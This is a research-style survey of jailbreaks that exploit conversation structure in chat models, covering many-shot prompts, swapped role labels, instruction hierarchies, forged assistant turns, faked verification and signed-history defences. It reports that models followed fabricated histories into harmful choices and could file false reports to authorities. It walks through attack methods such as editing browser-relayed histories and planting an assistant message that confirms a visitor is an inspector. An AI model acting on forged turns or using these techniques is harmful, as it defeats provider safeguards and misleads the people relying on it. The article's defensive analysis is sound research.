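A provider can also use software to classify or modify a prompt before the model receives it. Anthropic reported more success with this than with changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested a version that added a warning before and after the prompt that the question might be a trick and that Claude 2.0 was free to refuse. With 205 invented exchanges, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing twenty examples of refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%.

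The position of the added text may explain part of that difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a single invented exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, at different places in the prompt. Without it, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 58% with the exchange at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the examples, and 4.2% with it after the final request, just before the model's reply. Twenty refusals at the far end of a long prompt may have been too distant from the final request to have much effect.

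The 2024 study didn't measure how the warning affected harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested their defence on such requests and found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 9.2% of them in one test, up from 9.0%. Scores on general ability barely changed. As with J-Anchor, though, the defence protects an open-weight model only if the person running the model chooses to use it.

### Real assistant turns and typed scripts

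An API customer can put each invented answer in a real assistant message. Anil and colleagues note that a person using ChatGPT or Claude's website can't do this. That person can still type or paste the exchanges into one user message as a script, with a name before each speech. With Claude 2.0, the two methods differed little even on the API, because the model's own format was also a script.

It's not clear how much the true label adds to the attack. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the start of the curve but barely changed its slope. They also seemed to make the attack stronger, possibly because safety training had used the normal labels.

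The group also examined the model's internal states when unrelated words, such as the names of fruit, replaced the role labels. They first found the direction in which the states at a normal assistant label differ from those at a normal user label. Over the first few exchanges, the states at the substitute words shifted along this direction to match the role each word stood for. The model had inferred from the conversation which word stood for the assistant, so it didn't need the true label to follow the pattern.

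Ackerman and Panickssery found a much larger difference with Llama 3.1 8B. With the real role markers and the longest prompts, the untrained model gave unacceptable replies to between 21% and 46% of harmful requests, depending on the test set and the judge. With made-up labels, which an attacker might use when the host removes the real ones, it did so for at most 1%. Insults were harder to suppress, and their rate fell only from about 96% to between 54% and 73%.

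This is the best evidence that the real label matters, but it probably overstates the effect for larger models. The made-up labels were unfamiliar as well as unofficial, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that such a small model partly failed to understand them. Neither study ran the cleaner test of sending a large model the same exchanges twice, once as real assistant messages and once as a plainly labelled script in a single user message.

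Removing role markers from users' text is still worthwhile for a company that runs a chat product, though it doesn't restrict API customers.

### Which features of the examples matter

Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of the exchanges matters, as the explanation based on in-context learning implies. They varied the examples given to Llama and Qwen models, filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The total length of the prompt mattered more than the number of exchanges in it, and the topic made little difference. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could be effective.

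The attacks differed from those in the 2024 study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. For these comparisons, Kim and colleagues began each prompt with an instruction meant to push the model towards harmful answers. When they used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. Long filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the harmful instruction without teaching them anything. The 2024 attack relied on the exchanges alone, and their content clearly mattered.

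*PANDAS* (2025) reports that adding more invented exchanges did not consistently make attacks more effective on models of about 8 billion parameters. It suggests that small models may be worse at using long prompts, or that their developers may have trained them against attacks of particular lengths.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of one harmful request as the number of harmful exchanges before it rose from one to sixteen. The states moved gradually from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones, where the models no longer tend to refuse. Chen and colleagues interpret this as temporary fine-tuning, in which each exchange acts like a small training update that disappears when the conversation ends.

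The observation is more convincing than the mathematics behind it. The derivation assumes that the exchanges act as a training step, which is what it is supposed to prove. Its formula also averages the effects of the exchanges instead of adding them, so it doesn't by itself explain why more exchanges have a larger effect on the model.

### How newer models fare

Large commercial models now resist the attack much better than Claude 2.0 did. In tests that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, it succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 exchanges, the success rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The attack worked far more often on the small open-weight models, succeeding on 63.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% to Qwen2.5 7B. The exchange counts may be unreliable, because the paper gives the Qwen figure for 32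 exchanges in one place and for 256 in another.

Attackers also have better options, such as gradually escalating over many turns, which in the same tests succeeded on 46% of requests to GPT-4o and 57% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

It's hard to tell which defences brought the many-shot rates down, since companies seldom describe their safety training in detail. Kim and colleagues do note that Meta reported better resistance in Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning. Longer reasoning may also help. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, usually became harder to attack when they spent longer reasoning, with important exceptions.

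*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested 256-exchange prompts on a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 80 harmful requests succeeded. OpenAI's API had blocked the prompts, so the result measures the provider's filter rather than the model. There is no clear public figure for how often such prompts would succeed if they reached the model, and comparable results for the newest models from other companies are hard to find.

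## Ranking the roles, and whom the ranking protects

A filter that blocks prompts with hundreds of exchanges stops one known kind of attack. Providers can also train the model to obey some roles over others, which is a more general defence. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI published the first training method for it in April 2024.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or strangers. In one example, an assistant opens an email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and it obeys. The paper compares this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges.

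The ranking put the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and last the outputs of tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message makes the model a car salesman, the model should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for one dollar. It should also turn down requests that are merely off-topic, such as a question about the equations of fluid flow. When an instruction doesn't fit, the model should ignore it and carry on if possible, and otherwise refuse.

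### What the 2024 training achieved

The model had to learn when to follow lower-ranked text and when to ignore it. For instructions compatible with higher-ranked ones, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. In one example, the developer asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage contains an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct answer is a list of the passage's verbs.

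For web pages, the group trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it when its injections confused the first. The group treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict. This rule is simple, but it also stops the model from following a page's instructions when the user would want it to.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including password theft, injections through tools other than browsing, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. Resistance to these rose by up to 34%, and the model's general ability stayed about the same. Describing the ranking in the system message, without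 training, worked much less well.

Wallace and colleagues took the gains on untrained attacks as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. That doesn't explain the jailbreak result very well, because in those tests the researchers put the attack in the system message, which nothing else in the conversation outranks. The training probably also made the model warier of any text that resembles an attack. Consistent with this, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

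None of the tests put an attack in the model's own outputs, so the study doesn't show how a model trained this way treats an assistant turn that somebody else wrote.

### Training and testing since then

Models also learn to rank roles from data that wasn't designed to teach a ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that modern training data consists largely of conversations with role labels, in which the model almost always obeys the system message. A model can learn from this to trust the system label. That trust makes a wrong label more dangerous, because text that reaches a privileged role gets more influence than it would in a model without a hierarchy.

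Adding levels makes the training harder because more pairs of levels can conflict. With *k* levels there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so three levels have three pairs and five have ten. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a method for five levels. According to the paper, no earlier published method had gone beyond three or four levels, and none had tested every pair. The method also weights violations differently in training, since a tool output that overrides a safety rule does more damage than a conflict between lower levels.

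Companies may train on more levels without publishing how. OpenAI tests how well models follow its rules with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. One clause requires models to follow higher-ranked instructions when they conflict with lower-ranked ones. The conversations can include messages in any role, including the assistant's. But the test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so it could expose a gross failure of the ranking but not give a good estimate of how often the ranking fails under attack.

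### The ranks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels.

| Level | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through system messages |
| Developer | The API customer, plus some defaults in the Spec |
| User | The end user, plus some defaults in the Spec |
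| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec, which context can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, quoted text, images and other data |

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with root rules still coming only from the Spec.

In the 2024 study, the system message belonged to the application's developer. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI reserves the system role for itself, and the API customer's instructions go in developer messages one level below. The model's own messages, which ranked third in the study, now have no authority.

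The lower rank for assistant messages makes sense, because the Spec explicitly lets developers send assistant messages that the model never generated. The model shouldn't have to follow an instruction in a fabricated message. It also shouldn't let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", change how it interprets higher-level rules.

A turn can still affect the reply without giving an order. Under the 2025 rules, a higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to text that has none. If an assistant turn contains a plan and the user replies "go ahead", the plan gains the user's authority, whoever wrote it. Earlier turns are also evidence of what people want. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions.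 An invented conversation could mislead the model about those intentions without breaking any rule about rank. The next section describes experiments on how strongly invented turns influence models.

The ranking also limits what someone can gain by pretending to be the provider. Under the 2025 Spec, an instruction gets its rank from the message that contains it, so a user who claims to be an OpenAI employee still has only a user's authority. In one of the Spec's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which all safety policies are off. The model must still refuse a request for sexual content about a minor, because no message, even one from OpenAI, can override a root rule.

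Anthropic uses a similar ranking of people and organisations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It names three principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should consider: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. *Understanding Principals*, which reproduces a chapter of the constitution online, gives the highest authority to Anthropic, acting through its official decision-making processes. Claude is supposed to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

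The same label can rank differently at different companies. A "system" message in Anthropic's API carries the customer's instructions, while in OpenAI's scheme it carries OpenAI's own. A customer who switches providers has to check what each label means.

### Who can write under each label

Both companies rely on position-based trust, meaning they give text authority based on its role or place without verifying who wrote it. This can work well if only the right people can write in that position. The table shows who can freely choose the words under each label.

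| Writer | User messages | Assistant messages | Tool results | Customer's instructions | Messages reserved for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a chat website | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Visitor to an app that keeps the history on its own server | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Visitor to an app that relays a message list from the browser | Yes | Yes | If the server allows it | If the server allows it | No |
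| API customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tools the customer runs | Yes | No |
| Person running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Strangers can also get text into a conversation without writing any messages. When a model reads a web page, the page's owner supplies part of the tool result but can't choose the text's role label.

The last column shows position-based trust at its strongest. If OpenAI's server is the only software that can add a system message, the label identifies the source. But the server provides this protection, so an open-weight model doesn't have it.

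The third row is the easiest to overlook. In an app of this kind, the visitor's browser stores the conversation and sends the whole list to the app's server with each new question. The server adds its API key and forwards the list to the provider. The developer doesn't have to run a database, but visitors control their own browsers and can edit the list before sending it. The provider receives a valid request from a paying customer, but a visitor may have written the assistant's lines. The developer may not notice, because the pages look the same to ordinary visitors wherever the conversation is stored.

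A server can solve part of the problem by rejecting any developer or system message from the browser and adding its own. It can't reject every assistant message, because the history the browser sends back includes the model's earlier replies. The simplest solution is to keep the conversation on the server and accept only the newest user message. Alternatively, the server can sign the history, which means attaching a code that only it can compute and checking that code when the history returns. The signature has to cover the whole conversation, because if the server signed each reply separately, a visitor could still delete genuine replies, reorder them or copy them in from another conversation.

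### Protection for the customer, not from the customer

Position-based ranking protects an instruction only from people who can't write at the same rank or above. For example, a customer's instruction not to discuss competitors is protected from a person who can write only user messages, and from web page text that arrives as a tool result. The model may still make mistakes, but the labels give it the information it needs to rank the messages.

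The ranking gives no such protection from the customer, the developer who builds the application. Wallace and colleagues assumed that only the developer could supply the system message. In their account of attacks, users attack applications and outsiders attack users, but the developer is never the attacker. This is reasonable for a company worried about its own users, but it overlooks the threat that the developer, who has the most control over the model's input, can pose to the provider or to someone the developer wants to harm.

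OpenAI's root and system levels address part of this gap. Both outrank the customer, so a customer shouldn't be able to cancel a safety rule with an instruction. In its account of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI describes these as hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and gives a request for help making a bomb as an example of where they apply.

But many requests are less obvious than that, and the model has to judge from the conversation whether a rule applies. The customer supplies the facts for that judgement, such as who is asking, why they want the answer and what the model has already agreed to. A customer who invents those facts doesn't need to give an order that the ranking would reject. Prefills and many-shot prompts also weaken refusals without claiming any authority. In these cases, the model's ability to recognise harm protects the provider, and the role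 labels add little protection.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, the new Model Spec treats manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users or developers as separate categories of risk. Ranking roles is a natural defence against the first. For the second, the model has to refuse some instructions even from someone entitled to give them.

One reply is that the provider knows who its customers are. A customer has an account, has agreed to a contract and a usage policy, and can lose access by breaking them. OpenAI monitors automatically for violations and, after human review, may refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. An established business has a lot to lose, and these measures probably deter most ordinary misuse better than anything the model could infer from the text.

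They provide accountability, however, and do not authenticate the text. An API key shows which account sent a request but not who wrote each message inside it. If a visitor forges a turn in the history that an app relays, the key belongs to the honest business that runs the app. Someone using a stolen key appears to be its owner. Even when the provider identifies the right person, it may do so only after the model has given the harmful answer, which is too late if the answer helps someone build a weapon.

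The model can't use the contract as evidence either, unless its input describes the contract. The 2025 Spec says that in API applications the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

### System messages in the middle of a conversation

Customers of Anthropic's API used to put all their system instructions in a separate field at the start of the request. Starting with Claude Opus 4.8, they can also insert system messages later in the conversation on supported models, which gives them more places to use their authority.

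The main reason to add a system message at the end of a conversation is cost. Changing the opening instructions would make the cached conversation unusable, while adding a message at the end leaves the cache intact. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the example of a coding session in which, after dozens of turns, the customer decides that all database queries must follow a particular safe form.

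These messages have the operator's priority, so they override the user's instructions if the two conflict. A later system message also overrides an earlier one and the opening instructions. Customers can use system messages to restrict what the model will do or to permit more. Anthropic's examples include telling Claude that the user has switched on automatic approval, and giving it standing consent to launch groups of AI agents, which can be expensive.

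The API limits where system messages can go in the list. A system message with text has to follow a user message, or an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's server. It must also be either the last entry or directly before an assistant turn, and it can't separate a request to use a tool from the tool's result. If the customer breaks one of these rules, the server returns an error. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists nearly the same restrictions for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

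These checks cover the order of messages, not their origin. If a customer's software copies a paragraph from a web page into a system message, the request is valid as long as the message is in an allowed place. Anthropic warns customers not to put web content, retrieved documents or raw tool output in system messages, because doing so gives the text operator-level authority. Following that advice is up to the customer, since the server receives only the finished message.

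Anthropic does recommend using a system message for one kind of lower-ranked text, a request that a user sends while Claude is working. For example, a user might ask Claude to run a set of tests, then ask it to update the project's list of changes while the tests are running. On most supported models, the app can pass on the second request in a system message after the next tool result, stating that it came from the user. Claude can then include the request in its current work instead of treating it as a new task. But the message has the operator's rank, and only its wording shows that the request is the user's, so a carelessly written app could give users more authority than its developer intended.

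Customers can also make a system message temporary. The client keeps it in the list, but it disappears from the model's input once a later user message follows. If a temporary message asks for a reply of under 50 words, the short reply remains in the conversation, but the model no longer receives the instruction that caused it. Even a genuine history can therefore contain assistant turns that the model cannot explain from its input.

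The operator's priority over the user has limits. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, including those in system messages. Telling Claude to ignore what the user said is less effective than telling it what has changed, so Anthropic advises operators to write system messages as context. This gives users some protection from operators, who outrank them, but the protection depends on the content of the instruction. Claude has to recognise that the instruction is against the user's interests, which is harder when the wording is neutral.

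Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can also ignore a genuine system message if it comes right after a tool result. Anthropic says it trained these models to resist injections in tool results, so they may treat the system message as untrusted too. For these two models, it tells customers to put a user's late request in the user message that contains the tool results, after the last result, and to put automatic reminders in a separate system message after that user message.

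The models' suspicion is understandable. *When Context Gets Root* mentions an attack called ChatInject, which puts forged role markers in a tool's output so that it looks like a more privileged message. If such an attack worked, the forged system message would appear exactly where these models treat the real one as suspect. The API does add a true role marker to the real message, but the two models evidently don't rely on it completely. Probes of other models, covered in a later section, suggest that a text's style can outweigh its label.

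More training might teach Sonnet and Haiku to recognise the true marker reliably. That would solve the problem for an honest customer whose reminders the models fail to follow. But the models still could not distinguish a reminder the customer wrote from one the customer copied from a web page.

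## Inventing earlier turns of the conversation

An API customer can also insert a single false reply into an otherwise ordinary conversation. The reply is a complete assistant message that the model never wrote, followed by a new question from the user. It doesn't have to contain an instruction or claim any authority, so the instruction hierarchy may give the model no reason to reject it.

A prefill supplies the first words of the reply, and the model continues from them. After a fabricated turn, the chat template closes the invented message, adds the user's new message and opens a new assistant message, so the model writes the whole reply. The fabricated turn can change the probability of every token in that reply, but it doesn't supply any of them. To get a harmful answer, it has to make a refusal less likely in the first few tokens, where safety training has the most effect. In principle,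 this makes it a weaker tool than a prefill. But a provider can reject every prefill, while an API that rejected every earlier assistant message could not hold a conversation unless it stored the history itself.

### The pull of an earlier answer

Models tend to keep their new answers consistent with their earlier ones, even when nobody asks them to. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this in 22 open-weight models using harmless questions. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded how the second answer changed. The two versions differed by only one token, so that token must have caused the change.

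The measure, called coupling, is a difference in log-odds:

*κ* = log[*p*(yes) / *p*(no)] after a planted "Yes" − log[*p*(yes) / *p*(no)] after a planted "No".

Suppose the log-odds that the second answer is "yes" are 1 after a planted "Yes" and −1 after a planted "No". The coupling is then 2, and the chance that the second answer is "yes" is 73% after the planted "Yes" and 27% after the planted "No".

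Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal states. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. The effect doesn't always favour the same word, though. In the three base models, a push along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for up to 21% of questions. The figure was between 14% and 49% in their chat-trained versions, and 96% in one later Qwen model. A planted answer therefore reliably influences the second answer, but it can be hard to predict which way.

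A planted answer has less influence on a model that would seldom give it. In one test, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a 2026 study of how models change their answers under pressure, replaced a model's usual answer with a minority answer from the model's own samples. When the user then expressed a fairly confident view, nine of ten models were 33 to 77 percentage points more likely to go back to their usual answer. What the user said made little difference.

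Inserting a plain falsehood works even less often. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, let a model answer truthfully for four turns, then replaced its fourth answer with a false claim and continued the conversation. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the claim, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it in 0.1% of later turns. Gemini adopted the same falsehoods 68.2% of the time when they appeared as text resembling a verified search result, and 94.0% of the time when they came with an instruction to treat them as true. But these claims contradicted facts that the models could already state correctly. A model has no such basis for rejecting an invented turn about something it can't check, such as who the user is or what it and the user agreed.

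### The Context Compliance Attack

In March 2025, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested whether a planted turn could bypass safety training. Their paper, *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, calls the method the Context Compliance Attack. In the invented history, the assistant had already begun to discuss a forbidden subject and offered to go further. The user then accepted the offer. The method needed no automated search for an effective prompt.

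They tried 11 tasks on 18 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi. The tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making a poison. Each task got up to five attempts and counted as completed if one succeeded. They checked the outputs by hand. Both sizes of Llama 3.1 completed all 11 tasks, GPT-4.5 completed nine and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed six. The two Llama 2 models completed none.

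This shows that the weakness existed at several companies at once, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack worked. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so a model that usually refuses can still fail most of the tasks. However, Russinovich and Salem report that the attack succeeded on the first attempt for most tasks, which suggests that the typical rate was well above 20%.

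The more serious gap is that they didn't publish baseline results for the same requests without the invented turn. Some models might have written the rant or a fight scene without that turn, and with only 11 tasks, a few easy ones would raise a model's score noticeably.

The evidence for Llama 2's resistance is stronger than it may appear, because attempts against each size failed up to 55 times in a row. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a true rate much above 5% would be unlikely. In the prefill tests of 2023, by contrast, the smaller Llama 2 answered most harmful requests. The difference may arise because Llama 2 almost always opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. A prefill skips that opening, but after a fabricated turn the model still writes it. The two studies used different requests, so this explanation is only a guess.

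The developers of all these models have since released successors. Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of the tests on the newer models, so the 2025 scores shouldn't be read as estimates for them.

### Evidence from later models

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, in use on about 8,000 sites, accepted the visitor's copy of the conversation without checking it, so a visitor could forge the assistant's messages without an API key. On 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking for the chatbot's hidden instructions worked 1% of the time without a forged assistant message and 55% of the time with one.

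In a test on a laboratory copy of such a chatbot, the group tried to get a shop's AI assistant to write computer code, although its instructions forbade unrelated tasks. Across 11 commercial models, the attack succeeded 38% of the time when the attacker's text was in an assistant message and never when it was in the user's message. The wording was similar, so the role label probably caused much of the difference. But the forged messages contained instructions, so the result reflects misplaced trust in the assistant role as well as any tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns.

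Earlier compliance with a milder request can have a similar effect. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models how to make regulated drugs. On average, the models complied 47% of the time when asked directly and 83% of the time when the conversation already showed compliance with an easier, related request. A later paper on refusals describes that earlier compliance as scripted, which would make it a fabricated turn. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from human writing, in which people usually follow through on their commitments.

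A model shown a history of harmful actions doesn't always continue it. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios, each with a record of three harmful actions. The model had to choose the next step from two safe options and two harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. When the system prompt also told them to stay consistent with the record, they chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

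The instruction wasn't enough by itself. When it was paired with a record of safe actions, no model made harmful choices more than 8% of the time. Smaller models were often less affected, perhaps because they follow such instructions less closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 14% and GPT-5.4 nano 7%. Several other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often made harmful choices even without the instruction.

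The invented record was in the user's message, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the assistant label. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing dangerous instructions. Still, an API customer controls both the history and the system prompt, and using both was far more effective than using the history alone.

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that people without API access can partly imitate earlier turns by typing something like role labels into a user message. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) likewise found that an invented dialogue inside one user message can partly pass for a real history.

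### Borrowed authority

An invented turn can also make a claim look already verified. Suppose a restaurant's assistant has instructions to show the kitchen's cleaning records only to food inspectors. A visitor who writes "I'm an inspector" has made an unsupported claim, and the assistant should ask for proof. But if the visitor can edit the history, they can insert a message in which the assistant thanks them for their badge number and confirms that they are an inspector, and then just ask for the records.

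The claim is the same, but it now appears as the result of an earlier check by the assistant. OpenAI's 2025 rules give assistant messages no authority, so the model doesn't have to follow the invented confirmation. But the model needs no new instruction to share the records, because its existing ones already allow inspectors to see them. The only open question is whether this person is an inspector.

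A careful model might detect that it has no way to check a badge, or that the conversation contains no result from a tool that could, but an API customer could forge the tool result too. The application is a better place for this check. It can record in its own database who has proved their identity, and consult that database before releasing the records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system of this kind for AI agents, in which a cryptographic key ties each session to a user. Claiming in a message that an owner approved an action gives the sender no extra rights.

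### Planted refusals and false alarms

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, argue that refusals and safety warnings in a conversation history also make later refusals more likely. Their attack, GRAF, therefore removes them from the history before the conversation continues. They illustrate the effect with example conversations. GRAF's high overall success rate doesn't show how large the effect is, because the attack also rewrites its later questions as it goes.

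Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, provides better numbers, though for refusals the models actually made. Jordan asked nine commercial models for a negative opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after the model had refused an unrelated, more extreme request. The earlier refusal lowered compliance on five models by roughly 12 to 31 percentage points. It raised compliance by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and 11 on Claude Opus 4.5, possibly because the second request seemed modest by comparison.

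Even the drops may not come entirely from the refusal. An earlier exchange in which the model answered an ordinary factual question also lowered compliance on all nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% when asked directly to 0.3% after the harmless question. Any earlier exchange might make a model more cautious about this kind of request, so a test of planted refusals needs a harmless exchange for comparison.

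Defenders can use the effect, as Chen and colleagues did when they placed a single invented refusal after a many-shot attack. But someone with access to another person's stored conversation could insert refusals to make the assistant less useful.

False history can also cause a model to step in when nothing is wrong. *DailySafe* (2026) includes 60 everyday cases in which changing one earlier user message creates or removes a danger. In one, a driver wants to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. The table shows how often each model went along with the plan.

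| Model | Danger in the history | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |

The models were right to respond to the facts they had. But because they rely on those facts, a forged height would usually lead them to stop a safe driver or let an unsafe one continue, and better judgement wouldn't prevent this because the error is in the input.

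A forged history of wrongdoing could have worse consequences if the model can contact other people. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, the two safe options were to stop and notify an authority, scored −10, or to pause and ask for a review, scored −6. Without the instruction to stay consistent, Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful option and averaged −9.80, so it must have notified an authority in 95% of scenarios. Notifying an authority was a good choice in the test because the record was true within the story, but if the record were forged and about a real person, the model would be making a false report. However, the scenarios listed reporting as an option, so they don't show how often a model would report someone on its own initiative.

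### Storing the history or signing it

Russinovich and Salem blamed the design of the APIs more than the models. Providers let the client supply the conversation history and trust what it sends. Microsoft's public summary, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, stated that ChatGPT and Copilot were not exposed to the attack because they keep the conversation on their own servers. This applies to the chat products, but GPT-4o was vulnerable in the tests, where the client supplied the history.

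One proposed fix is for the server to keep the history, though storing every conversation is expensive. After Kaya and colleagues reported the plugin flaw, the developer of the most popular plugin moved the history to the server within about two months. Another developer replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and added a warning in the logs instead.

Russinovich and Salem's second proposal was a cryptographic signature, which lets the client keep storing the conversation. They didn't specify a design, but a common one would work as follows with the knock-knock joke from OpenAI's guide:

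1. The client sends "knock knock." and the model replies "Who's there?"
2. The server computes a hash of the two messages and their roles. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if even one letter does.
3. The server combines the hash with a secret key to make a code, and returns the code with the reply.
4. The client adds "Orange." and sends all three messages back with the code.
5. The server recomputes the code from the first two messages. If the codes match, it passes the conversation to the model, and otherwise it returns an error.

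For longer conversations, the server can compute each fingerprint from the previous one: *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *roleₙ*, *textₙ*), where *H* is the hash function. The code for *hₙ* then covers every message up to that point, in order. If a programmer types "Who's there?" by hand, the message has no valid code, even though the words match what the model would have said. The code gives the server evidence of origin that the text alone can't provide, and the server needs to store only its key.

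The check itself is very reliable and takes little storage or computing time. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, found that integrity checks caught all 126 altered histories for each model they tested, with no false alarms. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, built a more elaborate system, with signatures from both the user and the server, meant to make AI conversations usable as legal evidence. It added 0.9% to the storage for a 21-kilobyte conversation, and its main operations took a few milliseconds at most.

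The main drawback of a strict check is that it would block honest uses. It would reject invented worked examples, corrected replies and summaries written by the client. It would also reject conversations trimmed with a sliding window, because dropping the oldest messages changes every later fingerprint. A customer couldn't move a conversation to another company's model unless the two companies agreed to accept each other's signatures. Researchers would need an exemption for the test histories they write.

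Ordinary chat features let people regenerate replies, edit old questions and delete conversations, so a real history often has branches. Xing and colleagues handle this by signing a tree of conversations, in which each new version of a reply starts a branch and a deletion leaves a marker. Their design records these changes as legitimate operations rather than tampering.

Branches also help attackers. After a refusal, a client can discard the last exchange, return to the previous signed point and ask again in different words. The code for that point is still valid because nothing before it has changed. Signing would stop GRAF from cutting warnings out of a reply, but not from dropping a refused question. To prevent dropped questions, the server would have to forbid people from regenerating replies and store the latest point in each conversation, which brings back some of the storage that signing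 was meant to avoid.

Time limits are also an imperfect solution. The system in *aiAuthZ* signs each user message with a timestamp and a one-time random number, and by default rejects anything more than 300 seconds old. That limit makes sense for a single command, but if it applied to a whole history, a user who closed an app on Monday couldn't continue the conversation on Thursday.

A provider could be less strict and accept unsigned assistant messages, but mark them as unverified in the model's input. Clients could then still send worked examples and summaries. The model's developers would have to train it to use the mark sensibly. This could be hard, because in many-shot attacks, invented exchanges can influence a model even under made-up role labels.

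A valid signature also doesn't show that the text is true. If a visitor persuades the restaurant's assistant to write that they are an inspector, the server will sign that sentence like any other. On an open-weight model, whoever runs the software can skip the check. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into such models, but a person who has the weights could probably remove the check through further training.

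According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the blocks that record Claude's reasoning so that, when a client sends them back, its API can verify that Claude produced them.

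## What providers still let clients write

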